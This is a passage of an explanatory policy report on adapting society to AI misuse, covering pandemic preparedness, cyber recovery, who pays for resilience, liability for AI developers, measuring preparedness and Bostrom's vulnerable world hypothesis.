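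In September 2026, UKHSA, the British government's health security agency, announced an England-wide programme of this kind called PRISM. It has £3 million over two years to extend sampling to selected hospitals and busy places such as transport hubs. The agency says PRISM could detect known and new threats from a single sample. During development it tracked strains of norovirus, the winter vomiting bug. This was a useful test, but it is easier than finding the first few cases of something new.

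Sewage monitoring doesn't reveal who is ill, and it works poorly where homes have no sewers. It also saves lives only if people act on its alerts.

### Masks and cleaner air

Each infected person passes a disease on to R others on average. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when it falls below. Measures that each fail to stop a disease can therefore succeed together. In this invented example, a disease starts with one case and an R of 2.5:

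| Measures | R | New cases in the tenth round of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | About 9,500 |
| One that blocks 40% of transmission | 1.5 | About 58 |
| Two that each block 40%, independently | 0.9 | Fewer than 1 |

Respirators, which are tight-fitting masks that filter fine particles, can help limit the damage. They also help keep services running, because people who operate power stations, water plants and hospitals can go to work at less risk. Governments have to store them in advance because every country wants more at the same time. The UK's health department spent £12.1 billion on protective equipment in 2020–21 and later wrote off £8.7 billion of its value, including £4.7 billion because prices had fallen since the purchase.

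Better ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs can reduce transmission in buildings. These measures start working before anyone notices an outbreak and don't require people to change their behaviour. Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs. 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5% of those that breathed air from the ward when ultraviolet lamps near its ceiling were on.

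Trials in people have been less encouraging. A randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no statistically significant difference in its main measure of respiratory infections, although a secondary analysis suggested a reduction of about 12%. Residents can still infect each other at close range or in rooms without lamps. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series on AI and economic power, recommends ultraviolet light in ventilation systems and triethylene glycol, a disinfectant vapour, but offers no trial showing how much either would slow a pandemic. For now, they are promising options to test. These air treatments would do little against a disease such as Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids.

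### A vaccine in 100 days

The first COVID-19 vaccines received emergency approval about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The 100 Days Mission, an international programme launched in 2021, aims to have accurate tests, a first set of treatments and a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a threat. The vaccine would be authorised for emergency use and ready to be manufactured at scale by then, so most people would still be waiting for a dose on day 100.

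Vaccine developers try to save time by preparing platforms, which combine a tested basic design with an established manufacturing process. When a new virus appears, they change the virus-specific part. They can also prepare trial sites and agreements with regulators. In a modelling study, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that having vaccines within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths from COVID-19.

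Even at this speed, a vaccine alone would come too late against a virus that spreads fast enough. If cases kept doubling every three days, they would double 33 times in 99 days, turning one case into 8.6 billion. Real outbreaks slow down long before that, but masks, cleaner air and other early measures would still be needed to slow the spread until the vaccine is ready.

### The Bundibugyo outbreak

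A natural outbreak in 2026 tested how fast the system now works. The Bundibugyo virus, which causes a rare form of Ebola and had no approved vaccine, spread through the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026), written by staff of CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines for epidemics, describes the early response. Officials declared an international emergency 12 days after the WHO received the first reports of cases, compared with 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials of an Oxford University candidate.

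Case counts come from allAfrica's *New Ebola Vaccine Trial Launches As Outbreak Spreads in DR Congo* (2026), CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) and allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Approximate day of the emergency | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 68 | First human trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine begins in the UK |
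| 1 August | 76 | 3,748 cases |
| 25 August | 100 | Still no approved vaccine |
| 13 September | 119 | Over 7,200 cases |
| October | 137–167 | Congo begins testing an existing vaccine against a related Ebola virus |
| 30 November | 197 | The Oxford vaccine enters the same trial; over 12,100 cases |

The trial that began in July tested safety and immune response in healthy volunteers. Only the trial in Congo can show whether a vaccine prevents the disease. Expert groups recommended adding two Bundibugyo vaccines to the Congo trial in early November, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). The 100 Days Mission therefore missed its target for this virus by a wide margin, although the early steps were much faster than a decade ago.

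Cases nearly doubled between 1 August and 13 September, which implies a doubling time of about 45 days if the two counts used the same definitions. At that pace, a nine-day delay adds about 15% to the case count, but the damage came from delays of months. About 4,900 cases came after 13 September, so a working vaccine on day 100 could have arrived in time for many of those patients.

A vaccine campaign would still have needed health workers who could find the right people to vaccinate. Lurie and Kelland describe surveillance and contact tracing in the area as far too weak to support one. According to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026), new cases were still appearing by the end of November among people whom nobody had been monitoring, and violence against health workers made the response harder. The report put deaths above 6,000.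 A region with better roads, more laboratories and no armed conflict might do much better, but a faster-spreading virus would leave any region less time to respond.

### Preparedness budgets in 2026

The programmes that would respond to a biological attack have mostly lost funding. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". In the 2024 financial year, research funding fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other priority diseases that the secretariat was already tracking. Only three vaccine candidates for any of these diseases advanced to a later stage of trials. But funding rose by 21% for platforms, which matter most for an unknown pathogen.

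In August 2025, the United States, the largest funder of all three types of platform, then ended 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. Some of the fastest COVID-19 vaccines used mRNA technology. The United States also closed its programme for next-generation COVID-19 vaccines and a network of centres that looked for antiviral drugs. Toner suggests preparing broad antivirals, among other measures, during the adaptation buffer, since they might work against a new virus. The secretariat will close in March 2027.

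Some funding is returning. In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and the UK pledged $240 million toward CEPI's plan for 2027–2031 (CEPI, 2026). But a month earlier, CEPI still needed $128 million in emergency funding for the Bundibugyo vaccines. Governments also have not finished the part of the WHO's Pandemic Agreement on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits of research on them. The secretariat had expected it in May 2026, but in late September the British government was still promising to complete the talks (*UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI*, 2026).

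Sewage monitoring in the United States has relied on temporary funding. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has given states more than $500 million to build a system that covers all 50. According to a funding request published by NEHA, an association of environmental health professionals, the CDC would have no money left to sustain the system after 30 September 2026. The administration's budget would cut annual funding from $125 million to $25 million, according to the Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026). Scientific and health organisations asked Congress for at least $120 million and a permanent budget line, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). Senators from both parties proposed expanding the programme, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying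 up*.

The system kept running in October. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* (2026) uses CDC data for the week ending 21 November. The article criticizes the agency for raising the threshold for "high" COVID-19 activity by more than 75% between 2024 and 2026, and says at least 37 states would be in a higher category under the old rules. Truthout is a campaigning outlet, and the new threshold doesn't change what the laboratories measure, but it can delay a response if hospitals or local officials act only when the category changes. Ladyzhets (2026), in *National COVID-19 trends, September 29*, also warned that a gap between CDC contracts would reduce the available data.

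Stable funding alone doesn't preserve a public health agency's ability to respond to an attack. Congress kept the CDC's 2026 budget roughly level at $9.1 billion, yet by May the agency had about 28% fewer staff than in late 2024, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*.

### Containing and repairing damage to infrastructure

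Network segmentation, the computer equivalent of quarantine, divides a network into parts with controlled connections between them, so that an intruder in the office email system can't easily reach the machines that run a factory. Suppose a company's network has ten equally important parts and an attacker gets into one. Without barriers, the attacker can reach all ten. If the barriers around the other nine each have an 80% chance of holding, the attacker reaches 2.8 parts on average. The benefit largely disappears if one administrator's password opens every barrier.

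Segmentation limits the spread, but the company still has to restore the parts it loses. It can do this from backups if the attackers can't reach them. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to damage their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. At least one copy therefore has to be offline. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya wiped the servers that controlled logins across the shipping company Maersk's worldwide network. Those servers had been copying data to each other, which protected against the failure of one machine but not against an attack on all of them. According to *Wired*, the only copy that survived was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it.

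Recovery from a backup can be slow or fail. The copy may be incomplete or contain the attacker's software, and restoring thousands of machines may take weeks. A company can check for these problems by regularly restoring its systems from the backup and measuring how long it takes. These drills also show which systems to restore first, since many programs won't start until the login system works.

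Manual controls let staff keep a service going while its computer systems are being restored. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies had people who knew how to use them. A more automated grid with fewer staff might have taken longer to recover.

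Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a response plan has to survive the event it is meant for. Instructions for a power cut are no use if stored only on a computer, and a hospital that loses its network needs its emergency phone numbers on paper.

### Jaguar Land Rover

At the end of August 2025, attackers broke into the systems of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The company shut down most of its systems to contain the intrusion, and its factories stopped for about five weeks. *The Guardian* reported that the company couldn't isolate individual factories or functions because its systems were so closely connected. The shutdown may have limited the spread, but it also stopped production at plants the attackers might never have reached.

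The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, with a likely range of £1.6–2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers. These figures come from a model published in October 2025, before production had fully recovered. JLR bore more than half of the loss. Each week of halted production cost it about £108 million, so restarting three weeks sooner would have saved the company over £300 million.

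Many suppliers suddenly lost their main customer, JLR, although nobody had attacked the suppliers' own systems. They needed cash, and better backups would not have helped them. In late September the government guaranteed a commercial loan to JLR of up to £1.5 billion, so taxpayers would cover the guaranteed part of any losses if the company failed to repay. The loan was meant to support the supply chain, but suppliers benefited only when JLR paid them. JLR restored its systems for processing supplier invoices before it restarted the factories, and in October it began paying some suppliers in advance. By then some smaller firms had already laid off workers.

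Nobody has publicly shown that AI played any part in this attack. The attack is evidence about how much damage a slow recovery can cause, but not about whether AI makes such attacks more common.

### Why the cause often doesn't matter

William Haddon's point that protection needn't address the cause of the damage applies to more than backups. Spain restored its transmission grid in about 16 hours after the blackout of April 2025, which was not an attack. The same procedures for restarting power stations would be useful after an attack. Respirators likewise filter airborne particles whether a virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist.

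Measures that limit damage after an attack are attractive when nobody can predict the next misuse. Suppose a city faces five kinds of attack, each with a 2% chance a year and each costing $100 million, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. A specialised defence that halves the chance of one kind saves an expected $1 million a year. A recovery plan that reduces the damage from all five by 20% saves $2 million. If storms and accidents add another 10% chance a year of the same damage, and the plan reduces that by 20% too, it saves $4 million.

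These measures are also useful in years without an attack. Cleaner air may prevent some cases of ordinary flu, and PRISM will track winter infections and drug-resistant bacteria. Everyday use gives governments a reason to keep funding them and lets staff check whether the equipment works.

Unlike storms, attackers target backups and may return by the same route, so a company has to find out how they got in before it restores its systems. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover. Measures that work against many kinds of attack reduce the need to predict which one will come, but responders still have to investigate what happened.

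### Limits of acting afterwards

Every measure that starts with detection comes too late for the first victims. Sewage monitoring can't find a virus until enough people carry it, and a hospital usually discovers ransomware when its screens lock. Cleaner air and network segmentation can limit some of this early harm because they are already working when the attack begins. Even with a perfect response, there is still a strong case for preventing attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

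Stockpiles also decay. The US government handed out about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and largely failed to replace them. In 2020, it sent some states old masks with rotted straps. If masks last five years, a government has to replace a fifth of them every year, and that spending is hard to justify in a year without an emergency. Hospitals can reduce waste by using the oldest masks in everyday work and replacing them with new ones. Reusable respirators last longer, though their filters need replacing too.

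Medical stockpiles are more useful against known diseases than new ones. In August 2026, international health organisations launched a shared store of vaccines against mpox, a viral disease, according to allAfrica's *Global Initiative Launched to Improve Access to Mpox Vaccines* (2026). Such a store can be ready on the first day of an mpox outbreak but may be useless against an engineered virus. The capacity to design and manufacture new vaccines takes longer to use but covers more threats, so neither fully replaces the other.

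Compensation addresses the narrowest range of harm. It can keep a supplier solvent, return a fraud victim's savings, or help a bereaved family with lost income and funeral costs, but it can't reverse a death. In June 2025, King's College Hospital's NHS trust confirmed that one of its patients had died during the attack on Synnovis, partly because of a long wait for a blood test result. Some attacks could cause so many deaths that no recovery plan would make them tolerable.

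## Who has to act, who pays, and how is success measured?

Backups, outbreak monitoring and spare respirators cost money before an attack, and the people who could pay for them are often not the ones who would suffer. Suppose a small company could spend £20,000 to secure a server that criminals might use to attack its customers. This would prevent £100,000 of expected harm, £10,000 of it to the company and £90,000 to its customers. The company would be £10,000 worse off if it secured the server, so it does nothing.

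Economists call such harm to others an externality. A related problem is free riding, where each person is tempted to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone, whether or not they contribute. Bengio and colleagues note that the benefits of resilience spread so widely that individual organisations may invest too little in it. Incentives don't fully explain why people underinvest in protection. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* points out that most individuals who say they care about security don't protect even their own systems, although the tools are readily available.

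### Weakest links, best shots and total effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that free riding depends on how people's efforts combine. Varian applied this idea to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

| What decides the level of protection | Example | Typical failure | What tends to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest effort (weakest link) | A supplier that hasn't installed a security fix gives attackers a way into its customers' networks | The least careful member makes everyone else's extra effort useless | A minimum standard, with help for members who can't afford it |
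| The highest effort (best shot) | One effective vaccine can protect people in every country | Everyone waits for someone else to develop it | Pooled funding for a few strong candidates |
| The sum of efforts (total effort) | Each extra testing site raises the chance of noticing an outbreak early | Everyone contributes too little | Shared budgets |

In Varian's model, member i of a group receives

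P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the member's effort, cᵢ the cost of each unit of effort, vᵢ the value to that member of a working system, and P(F) the chance that the system works given the group's combined effort F. Members add effort only while it pays for them personally. If F is the sum of all efforts, the member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest free ride. This extreme result comes from the model's simplicity, but the tendency is realistic. As a group of identical members grows, the ideal amount of protection rises while the amount they provide stays the same.

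In weakest-link protection, by contrast, members who do too little also lose their own protection. Identical members can therefore reach the ideal level of protection without outside help, provided each trusts the others to do their part. When costs differ, the member with the highest costs relative to its benefits sets the level for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include a member whose relative costs are high. A hospital may therefore gain more by paying for a small supplier's security than by improving its own.

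A hospital could also invest in recovery, since its backups still work even if its supplier does nothing. In the network models of Johnson (2010), members can choose this kind of self-insurance as well as self-protection.

Many real cases are mixtures. Outbreak monitoring depends mostly on total effort, but a virus may first appear in the one region that has no monitoring. A vaccine needs only one successful design, but many factories and clinics have to make and deliver it.

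Varian also adds an attacker to the model. If defending costs less than attacking, relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from resuming. If attacking costs relatively less, the defender has to spend as much as possible and the attacks continue. AI that makes attacks cheaper without making defence cheaper can move a target from the first situation to the second.

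### Volunteers who maintain everyone's software

Companies build products on free software that a few volunteers or poorly funded projects maintain. PHP, with its one full-time employee, is a recent example. OpenSSL encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites, yet in the years before 2014 it received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. In April 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from servers. Large technology companies then pledged millions of dollars to critical open-source projects. They could have paid earlier, but no single company had enough reason to fund software its competitors used too.

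Attackers can also take advantage of maintainers who lack help. One unpaid maintainer looked after XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts pressed the maintainer to share control. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden way in for attackers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, happened to notice that logins were taking half a second longer than usual and found the cause before the code reached most systems.

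Making volunteers legally responsible for flaws in their code would probably lead many of them to quit. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 exempts unpaid contributors and puts the main duties on companies that sell products containing the code. This makes sense because those companies earn the revenue and can pay for repairs. Most of the duties have yet to take effect.

### Ways of paying

Public budgets suit protection that nobody can sell, such as outbreak monitoring. Germany's federal government has funded open-source maintenance since 2022. Governments can also create a market, for instance with an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product if someone develops it. But a budget lasts only as long as the political interest in it, as the recent cuts to pandemic research show.

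Duties on intermediaries don't depend on yearly budgets. These duties work best when a few companies handle most of the harmful transactions and can recognise them, as British banks often can with fraud. The companies usually pass some of the cost on to customers. Companies that can't easily tell harmful activity from lawful activity may block both.

Insurers can reward precautions by charging less to companies with offline backups. But insurance works badly when many customers suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If the losses all come from one software flaw that hits every company together, the expected payment is the same, but the insurer owes $1 billion once in a century on average.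 Insurers therefore try to exclude the largest attacks. The drug company Merck's insurers refused to pay its $1.4 billion claim after the NotPetya cyberattack, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and Lloyd's of London now requires cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

Philanthropy can start quickly and pay for work that neither voters nor customers demand. But donors choose the causes and can stop funding them at any time.

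### Should AI developers pay?

According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of their products' risks. If they had to pay for more of the harm, they would have more reason to reduce it. Developers earn money from the capability and usually learn of a new danger before anyone else. They may also have cheap precautions available, such as warning software maintainers before a release. Lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, and under standard theory that party should be liable. Liability also leaves developers free to find the best precaution, so a regulator doesn't have to know it in advance.

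The strongest argument against making developers pay is that they didn't commit the crime. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object to restrictions that burden toolmakers and law-abiding users because of a few criminals. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals. Courts and officials later reversed those limits, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan are arguing against restrictions on releasing AI models, but heavy liability could have the same effect, because a developer that had to pay for every misuse of an open-weight model would probably not publish the weights.

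Liability is still milder than a ban by their own criteria. They consider an intervention more "extraordinary" if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal democratic processes. Damages that a court awards after an attack clearly meet only the second criterion.

Liability also faces practical problems. Victims often can't prove that an attacker used AI, let alone which model. A foreign developer may ignore a court's judgment, and no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of enabling a $100 billion catastrophe. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves that chance would save society an expected $500 million a year, but it would save the company only $50 million, so the company would not buy it.

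Varian identifies a problem with strict liability, under which one party pays for the harm even if it was careful. If a developer had to compensate a hospital in full for every attack, the hospital would have little financial reason to keep its own systems secure. Varian finds that a negligence rule works better when protection depends on both parties. Under that rule, a court sets a standard of care, and a party pays only if it fell short. If the hospital has met the standard, the developer has to meet it too or risk paying for the damage.

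The case for holding developers to a standard of care is therefore stronger than the case for making them pay for all misuse. A levy on AI sales could fund shared defences without anyone having to prove what caused an attack, but it would raise little from developers who give their model weights away.

### The money so far

Britain has funded research on societal resilience through its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society relies on. AISI later launched a £5 million fund, also with up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Societal resilience is only one of the new fund's four priorities, and the other three (safeguards, control and alignment)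 concern AI systems themselves, according to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*. The UK's fraud reimbursement rule, by its evaluators' estimate, costs payment firms more than four times the combined value of both AISI programmes every year.

The largest private pledge is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It covers both AI resilience and curing diseases, and the foundation has not published a deadline or a split between the two. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the foundation promised to give at least $1 billion within a year. That sum also covers jobs and community programmes, according to an update from OpenAI.

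Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, covering biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only the first two areas are mainly adaptation to misuse, so funding for that is probably well below $130 million. Separately, the Foundation announced more than $125 million for public health data in September. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) justifies this with the public-goods argument that no single institution has enough reason to pay for some valuable datasets. In October, the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

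OpenAI is contributing mostly in kind. On 3 September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support, starting with American water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and community banks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. These are sensible places to start, because many of them could be weakest links. But OpenAI sets the price of its own tools, so the pledge may cost it far less than $1 billion, and it may gain customers. A utility without engineers also can't do much with a list of security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* describes a pilot that addresses this by combining access with hands-on help.

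### Why governments find restriction easier

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it requires many organisations to work together. Legislators have to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to build warning systems and get information to hospitals, schools and power companies. In the United States, they argue, decades of added procedures and ways to block decisions have made this kind of work very hard. By contrast, the president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. Restrictions are also more morally satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

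The history of DNA screening supports part of this explanation. The White House took 18 months to replace one screening framework, and the new policy still depends on a standards agency without guaranteed funding. But some adaptation needs less cooperation than the explanation implies. For example, one British regulator changed the behaviour of every major bank by making banks repay fraud victims. And once many developers have a capability, restricting it takes more than a single decision.

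### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. The first is to assess how a particular AI capability could lead to harm. Evidence can come from pre-release tests, usage data and incident reports. The second is to choose responses by comparing their costs, their likely effect and the harm they would do to legitimate activity. The third is to carry out the chosen responses and measure the results, then expand, change or drop each response and start again.

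A bank might find from customers' reports that most victims of voice-cloning fraud sent money within an hour of the call. It could then test a warning message against a delay on large transfers, and keep whichever prevented more fraud for each legitimate payment it held up.

The cycle can stall even when experts agree on the answer. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of smoking, where governments took decades to act after the harm was well understood. Officials and the public may not know about a solution, the responsible institutions may lack staff or money, and countries may fail to coordinate. Delay is a particular problem with AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and the White House spent longer than that on its DNA screening policy.

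### Measuring how well prepared a society is

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a country's preparedness with indicators in three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover right after a shock, and possible indicators include medical stockpiles and the speed of installing software fixes. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term efforts to reduce risk, such as DNA screening rules.

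They tried the framework on Australia using public data. The results suggested that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of chemical and biological purchases, and its government's cybersecurity. But they had no agreed standard for "prepared enough" and didn't calculate an overall score. Much of the data was out of date, and they found no cybersecurity index that published its components in a useful form.

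High scores may also fail to predict how a country performs, because it is easier to count laboratories and plans than to know whether leaders will use them. For biological risks, Gandhi and colleagues relied partly on the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then suffered heavy losses from COVID-19. After adjusting for age and under-reporting, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, but the United States remained an exception.

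*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The researchers defined 16 indicators and searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence of each. The documents gave the strongest coverage to areas where resilience also helped sell products, such as security tools and ways to verify an agent's identity. Coverage was weaker for commitments that could cost the company money, including emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed and public reporting of incidents.

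The method measures what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what the company does. Most indicators concern failures of AI agents more than deliberate misuse. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents.

Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". For example, plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage.

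### Why few incidents don't prove that a defence works

A period with few reported incidents doesn't necessarily mean that defenses worked, because attackers may have lost interest, moved to another target or escaped notice. After the October software disclosures, for instance, nobody could tell how much of the quiet was due to emergency repairs and how much to the difficulty of the attack. A rise in reported incidents can also mislead if it comes from better detection.

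When attacks are rare, years can pass without one by chance. If serious attacks occur on average once every ten years, the probability of five years without one is 61%. If a new defence halves the rate, that probability rises to 78%, so five quiet years do little to show whether the defence works. It would take about 30 years without an attack to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in ten years.

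Drills produce evidence much faster. A regulator could send 100 disguised test orders to DNA companies, with safeguards so that nobody received anything dangerous. If the companies refused 90, the true refusal rate for such orders would probably be between 82% and 95%. A hospital can disconnect its main system and time the recovery. Neither test measures how often real attackers will try, and a clever attacker may do something the organisers didn't think of.

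Randomised trials can measure how well a defence works when the harm is common, as the hospital trial of phishing training did. A staggered rollout is often more practical. A regulator could introduce a fraud measure at different banks in random order and compare the banks using it with those still waiting. Britain's reimbursement rule began at every bank at once, so this comparison was impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends gradual rollouts, modelled on clinical trials, to study AI's effects on mental health.

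Such a comparison can overstate the benefit if criminals switch to the unprotected banks. Suppose two groups of banks each have 100 fraud cases a month. After one group adopts the measure, its cases fall to 80, while the other group's rise to 110. The difference between the groups is 30 cases, but total fraud has fallen by only 10, so evaluators have to track the total too. Some customers also wait longer for protection, but this adds little harm if the regulator couldn't have supervised every bank at once anyway.

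Nobody can run a trial to see whether a defence prevents an engineered pandemic, but governments can test the separate steps. For example, they can measure how soon sewage monitoring detects each winter's flu and how quickly respirators reach hospitals. Good results on each step don't guarantee that the steps will work together, so some drills should cover the whole response, from the first alert to the final delivery of supplies.

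## When is adaptation not enough?

Adaptation usually works by trial and correction, as it did with road safety and British bank fraud. The argument that this could fail for AI misuse has four premises.

Adaptation is not enough when the harm is done before defenders can correct their mistakes. A bank that loses money to a new scam can change its controls the next day, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone knew which defence had failed. Failed attacks may give a warning, but only if somebody notices them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993 without infecting anyone, and the authorities learned of it only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the city's subway in 1995.

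Capabilities may also spread faster than institutions change. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, while the White House took 18 months to replace one DNA screening policy. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work around it. But they acknowledge that an attacker can skip these steps.

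Several threats may arrive together, so that the defences against them need the same engineers, officials and money. Suppose a government can build only one major defence at a time, each takes six months, and it gets eight months' warning of each threat. If three warnings come a year apart, every defence is ready in time, but if they come together, the second is four months late and the third ten months late. Toner says her strategy could fail in this situation. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of misuse come within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and possible loss of control over AI.

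Some attacks may have no affordable defence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, governments could not have removed the materials from circulation or protected cities against the explosion.

Irreversible harm combined with any one of the argument's other three premises is enough for a catastrophe. If the harm is reversible, a late defence allows more damage, but society can still learn from the first attacks.

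### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition".

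That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out a serious crime. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require countries to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

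The kind of vulnerability closest to AI misuse is a technology that lets small groups cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines that a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably end within a few years. The work is equally hard in both cases, but in the second only one team has to succeed. If ten teams tried each year and each had a 10% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed within three years would be 96%.

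Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. No evidence so far shows that AI has created such a vulnerability. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, which used a harmless virus, found no clear increase in novices' success.

### Four remedies

One remedy is to restrict technological development. Stopping it entirely would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom considers permanent stagnation a catastrophe in itself. He prefers to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection comes first. Delaying an AI release until a defence is ready follows the same principle, but it helps little if attack remains permanently easier than defence.

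Another approach is to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a disaster. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five powers of ten, halving the group prevents the disaster in about 6% of cases, since a factor of two is only 0.3 powers of ten. Vetting is more useful in the early years, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use the technology.

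The remaining two are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends suspicious ones to officers, who can dispatch the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of global output. Governments would also have to cooperate, because a virus released in a country without such policing could spread to all the others.

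Critics often miss that this argument is conditional. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's statement that the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is likely. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

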